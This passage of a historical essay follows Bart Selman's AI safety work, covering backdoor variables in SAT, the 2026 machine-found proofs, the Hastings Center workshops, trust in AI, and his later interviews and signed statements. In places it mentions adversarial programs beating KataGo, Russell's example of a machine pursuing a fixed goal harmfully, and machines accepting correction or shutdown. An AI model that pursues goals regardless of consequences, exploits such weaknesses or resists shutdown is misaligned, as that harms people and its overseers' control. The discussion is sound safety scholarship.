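Complexity theory was poorly suited to the forecast Selman had promised FLI. Complexity classes describe how hard the worst cases become as inputs grow, but many important tasks have a fixed size. His slides put Go in the hardest class, which is correct when the board can be any size. But in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, on the usual 19 by 19 board. Go's complexity class was no help in predicting this, because the usual board has a fixed size and a program can beat people without playing perfectly.

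Selman responded by studying typical cases, as he had since the backdoors paper. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory rules out superhuman AI, because SAT programs had already solved problems that looked hopeless in a worst-case analysis. The theory is less useful for predicting successes than for explaining them, because researchers usually discover that a problem has a convenient structure when a program solves it.

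Backdoors also have limits as explanations. If the Erdős formula for 1,161 terms had a strong backdoor of 30 variables, a person following the proof would still face a billion cases, each with its own contradiction. They would know which variables mattered but not why every case fails. Backdoors explain more when there is a solution. The 12 variables in the delivery problem may well show a manager which few decisions settled the rest of the plan.

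Even a known backdoor may not make a problem easy to solve. According to *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017), if P and NP differ, there are families of formulas whose strong backdoors are easy to find but whose satisfiability is still hard to decide. Selman and his co-authors claimed only that there was hope "in the context of automated reasoning", where a problem, unlike a large neural network, comes as an explicit list of variables and rules.

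### Two machine results of 2026

In October 2026, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of complexity theory's main working assumptions. It stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each bracket has three terms, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published a faster algorithm with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal version of its Claude model had discovered.

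Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For n variables, the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n divided by the square root of log n, which is slower than n. P versus NP remains open. The algorithm does not improve on existing methods for some other well-known problems in NP, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

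The practical gain is also small. If the formula's unspecified constant were 1 and its logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would fall only from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. Programs that exploit the structure of typical problems therefore matter as much as before. The refutation does more damage to the plan to use complexity theory to set limits on AI. Many results about the hardness of particular problems assumed this hypothesis, and an AI system showed that it was false. Fortnow notes that those results may still be true but now need other support.

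The refutation also supports Selman's hope that people can understand what machines discover. Anthropic posted its paper with a label indicating that humans understood "some parts". Within days of OpenAI's announcement, two researchers had written simpler proofs. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published one that they called elementary and self-contained. It is 18 pages long (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in exploring definitions and approaches. People therefore found a readable version with a machine's help, though not by looking for backdoor variables.

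The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has been harder to understand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It had about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes four machine checks, which all finished without errors. By 25 November there was a version of 76,000 lines, which he also checked.

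A shorter proof is not necessarily one that people understand. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second version has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which the guide proves outright. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the first reactions, Torres (2026) points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. The quick success with the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that he may be too pessimistic, although Alpöge's proof draws on far more mathematics.

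### The 2018 forecast

Selman made his clearest forecast in an FLI interview, *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (Creighton, 2018). He said that people would still find machines "very much lacking in understanding" in ten years, but that machines would probably have the knowledge of a young adult in twenty or thirty. He pointed out that reasoning programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to millions in about 25 years, but thought they were still poor at everyday inferences that people make easily. In the article's example, a human who sees a person in a football kit cycling down a street guesses that this is a footballer, but the AI of 2018 probably would not.

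The forecast was too cautious. The AI systems of late 2026 routinely make that kind of inference and know far more than any young adult, at least twelve years before the earliest date he gave. His ten years don't end until 2028, and people still argue about what counts as understanding. But a system that found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as very much lacking in understanding, at least in mathematics. The "consensus" he reported in his 2015 proposal, that AI would reach human level on a range of tasks within one or two decades, was more accurate than his own later estimate.

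He was also wrong about the method machines would use. In the interview he said they would have to break away from pattern recognition to understand and explain their solutions. The systems that produced the proofs of 2026 are neural networks, and the formal logic used in Selman's field served mainly to check their work.

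## The Hastings Center workshops and Selman's later public statements

Wendell Wallach, who had co-written a book on how to make machines sensitive to right and wrong, left San Juan thinking that FLI had invited too narrow a group. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, written with Gomes and colleagues, he recalls meeting few people from machine ethics, engineering ethics or resilience engineering, the design of systems that recover from failures with little damage. There were also few who studied "normal accidents", which happen in complex systems even when nobody has done anything wrong. Wallach concluded that the organisers either knew little about this work or did not think it a high priority.

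He accepted that these fields dealt mostly with nearer-term problems, while the conference was mainly about far more capable AI. But his criticism still has merit. Researchers who study pilots and autopilots, for example, already knew a lot about the handovers from machine to human that the priorities document recommended studying.

Wallach discussed the problem with Stuart Russell, and they planned a series of workshops to bring these people together. Selman and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined them as co-chairs. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for funding. FLI's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* gives the amount as $180,000, about seven times Selman's grant for complexity theory.

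The first workshop almost certainly took place in April 2016. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, dates it to 24–26 April, with 25 participants, and the second to 30 October–1 November. The third was due in spring 2018. Wallach and his co-authors write that the workshops began in autumn 2015, but Kumar's dates are exact and come from much nearer the time. Autumn 2015 may be when the co-chairs began work on the project.

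### Values, recommendations and a congress that never met

The project's four themes were cooperation between fields, machines that respect human values, the balance between near-term and long-term risks, and AI governance.

The dispute about values continued through all three workshops. Russell and other AI researchers wanted to achieve value alignment by having systems learn from people's behaviour. Such a system could behave well without any moral reasoning of its own. Researchers in machine ethics wanted the machine itself to reason about right and wrong, at least within limits. For example, a robot looking after an elderly person might have to decide whether to bring medicine on time or recharge its battery first.

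The philosopher Shannon Vallor described the dispute for the final report. She explains that ethicists doubted anyone could turn justice or dignity into preferences for a machine to maximise, but that their own usual method, writing rules in advance, fails in situations the designers have not foreseen. Wallach told Kumar that philosophers tended to "overplay the difficulties" and computer scientists to underplay them.

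Russell asked participants at one workshop whether they would want to start work on controlling superintelligence now if there were even a ten percent chance of it within fifty years. They all agreed that they should take the possibility seriously but disagreed about how much money to spend on it. Wallach and colleagues also quote Selman as saying in January 2015 that "a majority of AI researchers now express some concern about superintelligence". On his slides he had referred more cautiously to "a good fraction" of researchers.

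The project ended with three recommendations. Universities should train people who understand both AI and ethics, and funders should support research centres for them. Funders should also pay for thorough studies of AI in individual industries, starting with health care. Companies, governments and laboratories should hold an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. The congress would begin creating an international body to monitor AI and find gaps in the oversight of AI.

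Wallach and Marchant compared such a body to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing. They thought legislation too slow for AI and preferred "soft law", such as technical standards and codes of conduct. Governments cannot enforce these directly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its public promises, but a company can avoid this by making none. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard.

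The congress did not meet by November 2019. About 70 people had discussed the plan in New York in September 2018, and the organisers then scheduled the congress for April 2020 in Prague. According to the congress's website, ICGAI, they cancelled it six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic and held smaller online events in 2021. At the first of these, Wallach was still complaining that no effective instrument existed to help governance initiatives cooperate, according to the transcript in Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021). The organisers proposed a Global Governance Network for AI, and their initiative ended that year.

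Wallach and colleagues claim that the workshops played a "seminal role" in creating an international community for AI safety and ethics. They were judging their own project, but they concede that its influence is "impossible to measure". The best evidence for some influence is Russell's 2018 statement that his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Selman co-founded, resulted partly from the workshops because some participants had connections with foundations that supported the center.

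### "The Need for Trustworthy AI"

Gomes and Selman wrote "The Need for Trustworthy AI", a chapter of the final report. In their 2017 slides, they had hoped people could often understand a huge computation through a few dozen key variables. In the chapter, they were less hopeful and asked how people could trust a machine without fully understanding it.

Decisions about the roughly 300 new hydropower dams proposed for the Amazon basin involve several goals, because the dams would produce electricity but disturb fish and the flow of sediment. No plan is best on every measure, so Gomes, Selman and their colleagues computed the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that cannot do better on one measure without doing worse on another. For a network of about 5 million river segments and four measures, they came within 5% of the true frontier. Officials can choose a plan from the results.

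Gomes and Selman expected later systems to weigh far more measures than a person can follow. Such a system could explain some individual trade-offs but not the whole analysis. Its advice might still be better than a human expert's, so people would need a reason other than a full explanation to rely on it.

They thought ordinary engineering could supply one for self-driving cars. Engineers can test the car with a human co-driver, analyse its behaviour mathematically and add backup systems. The car has to be much safer than a human driver, but it does not have to be perfect.

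Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched possible moves and replies 15 to 20 moves ahead, according to the chapter. Nobody could repeat the search by hand, but people can understand the method and see why it would avoid a quick defeat. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 by having it play against itself, depends much more on a neural network's evaluation of each position. Specially made images can fool image-recognition networks, so Gomes and Selman suspected that unusual positions might fool AlphaZero. They considered it less trustworthy than Deep Blue, although it was the stronger player.

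Their suspicion was reasonable. In 2023 researchers trained a program that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program of AlphaZero's type, even though human amateurs could beat the new program. But the comparison shows only that Deep Blue may be harder to trick. Someone who just wants good chess advice has more reason to rely on AlphaZero.

Their last example is the computer proof about the Erdős discrepancy problem. The program that found the proof was too complicated to verify, but it also wrote the proof out in tiny steps that a short, simple program can check. Mathematicians can therefore accept the result without trusting the program that found it, as they can with the computer-checked proofs of 2026. This solution would not work for the dams, because a good decision has no formal definition that a program could check against.

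Gomes and Selman concluded that careful testing would probably be the only basis for trusting some systems. They suggested that AI might need professional organisations like those that help people trust doctors and engineers. In San Juan, Selman had put provable constraints first among his safeguards, but he now expected proof to cover fewer systems. Their own chess example shows the danger of relying on tests. AlphaZero could win thousands of ordinary games without revealing a weakness that an opponent might find by looking for it.

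### The panel of December 2018

Selman, Russell, Wallach and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, presented the project in New York in December 2018. The transcript, Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows that they agreed on the need for other disciplines but not on what to worry about.

Russell talked mainly about machines that pursue a fixed goal whatever the consequences. A machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours to run more trials. He wanted machines to remain uncertain about what people want, so that they would have a reason to accept correction or let people switch them off.

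Selman expected specialised systems in areas such as medicine, engineering and driving to come before a single superintelligence, which he did not expect soon. He thought this would let researchers deal with trust one area at a time. He mentioned estimates that self-driving cars could cut traffic deaths by 90%. Where goals conflicted, he wanted AI to show people the trade-offs and leave the decision to them. This works for planning dams, where people have time to compare options, but Russell was concerned with machines that act on their own.

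Selman also hoped that designers would choose trustworthy methods even if they had to "give up a little of performance". He did not explain why competing companies would do this.

Rossi was more confident about companies. She said large ones such as IBM felt responsible for finding and fixing problems in their technology, and compared ethics to traffic laws, which let people drive faster because they know what to expect. Selman was concerned that companies were making some of the most exciting advances and keeping the results to themselves. Academics could read about AlphaGo's principles, for example, but could not examine its trained network. Russell replied that the industry had been surprisingly open about its ideas. Both were right about DeepMind, but outsiders need more than a published method to look for flaws in a particular system.

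### The podcast of May 2021

Selman was president of AAAI when he gave a long interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He called alignment a real problem and a "very fundamental research question". In 2015 he had told Popular Science that a system might reach its goal in a way that nobody anticipated, and by the time of the interview he had an example from his own research.

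It came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Older planning programs could manage about a hundred pushes, but his group trained a neural network that solved puzzles needing 1,500 to 2,000. They then found that the network had no general idea of a corner. A human beginner learns within a minute that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The network learned this only for the corners in its training puzzles, so a high score did not show that it knew what any human player would know.

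Selman doubted that solving the technical problem would be enough, because people disagree about values more than alignment researchers tended to assume. He also feared that AI would become so profitable that companies would neglect alignment. He pointed to social networks, where fairly simple programs that maximised people's attention had helped spread false news. He said a better algorithm would not fix this, because the companies earned money from the attention.

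His view of superintelligence had changed more. In January 2015 he had said it was "not that big of a worry for us". In 2021 he thought its creation was inevitable and an existential threat was "indeed also there". He believed people could manage the threat, and he expected more immediate trouble from cyberattacks. He guessed artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was 20 to 25 years away. He expected it to emerge as specialised systems merged.

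Selman did not believe that a superintelligence would surpass people in everything. He thought it would easily outperform them at chess or mathematics but might have nothing especially clever to say over dinner about income inequality. This is a good point about questions that depend on values, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a system could break into computer networks or outwit its operators without knowing how to solve inequality.

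Selman saw both benefits and risks in competition. In San Juan he had listed companies' investment as a reason for AI's progress. In 2021 he said that rivalry between the United States and China brought more money for research, including safety research, but that secrecy would make the risks harder to control. He wanted countries to share their work, and AAAI was asking for public computing facilities so that a few large companies would not dominate research. He also thought some businesses might need regulation, which the 2015 letter had not asked for.

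The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that sharing would speed up AI and help malicious users. Selman accepted this but thought openness was better on the whole, as in synthetic biology. Perry then asked why anyone would share a machine that could make every later invention by itself. Selman answered that science has no final invention, and that even a dominant country would have to consider other countries' nuclear weapons. Those weapons might discourage the dominant country from abusing its lead, but they give it no reason to share the machine.

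In 2015, Selman thought researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones. In 2021 he was "definitely" in favour of treaties to limit autonomous weapons, and warned that such weapons could be as dangerous as nuclear ones. He liked the principle that a human should always take part in a decision to kill. But a defensive system might have only a fraction of a second to react, so he thought people would have to judge each system's safeguards separately. This would be harder to enforce than a simple ban, because armies could describe many weapons as defensive.

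He hoped that countries would see a shared interest in limits, and that talks about weapons would prepare them for agreements on other dangers from AI. The United Nations talks on these weapons in Geneva have run since 2014 without producing a treaty, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 Selman signed FLI's open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before. The letter also called for more regulation and independent audits. The 2015 letter had asked for research, which companies could support without changing their plans. The pause would have delayed the leading companies' work and cost them money, and they did not agree to it.

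Selman had ended the 2021 podcast by warning that fear of the risks might stop people from developing useful AI. His support for a short pause on the most powerful systems is consistent with that warning, but it shows that he was willing to accept some delay.

Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had not mentioned this danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were able to sign the statement because it proposes no research programme, pause or law. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Selman, also signed. In 2009 that panel had considered telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

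In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Fortune, 2025). This went much further than the 2015 letter, which had recommended safety research alongside progress in AI. Under the ban, developers of superintelligence would have to wait until that research had succeeded.
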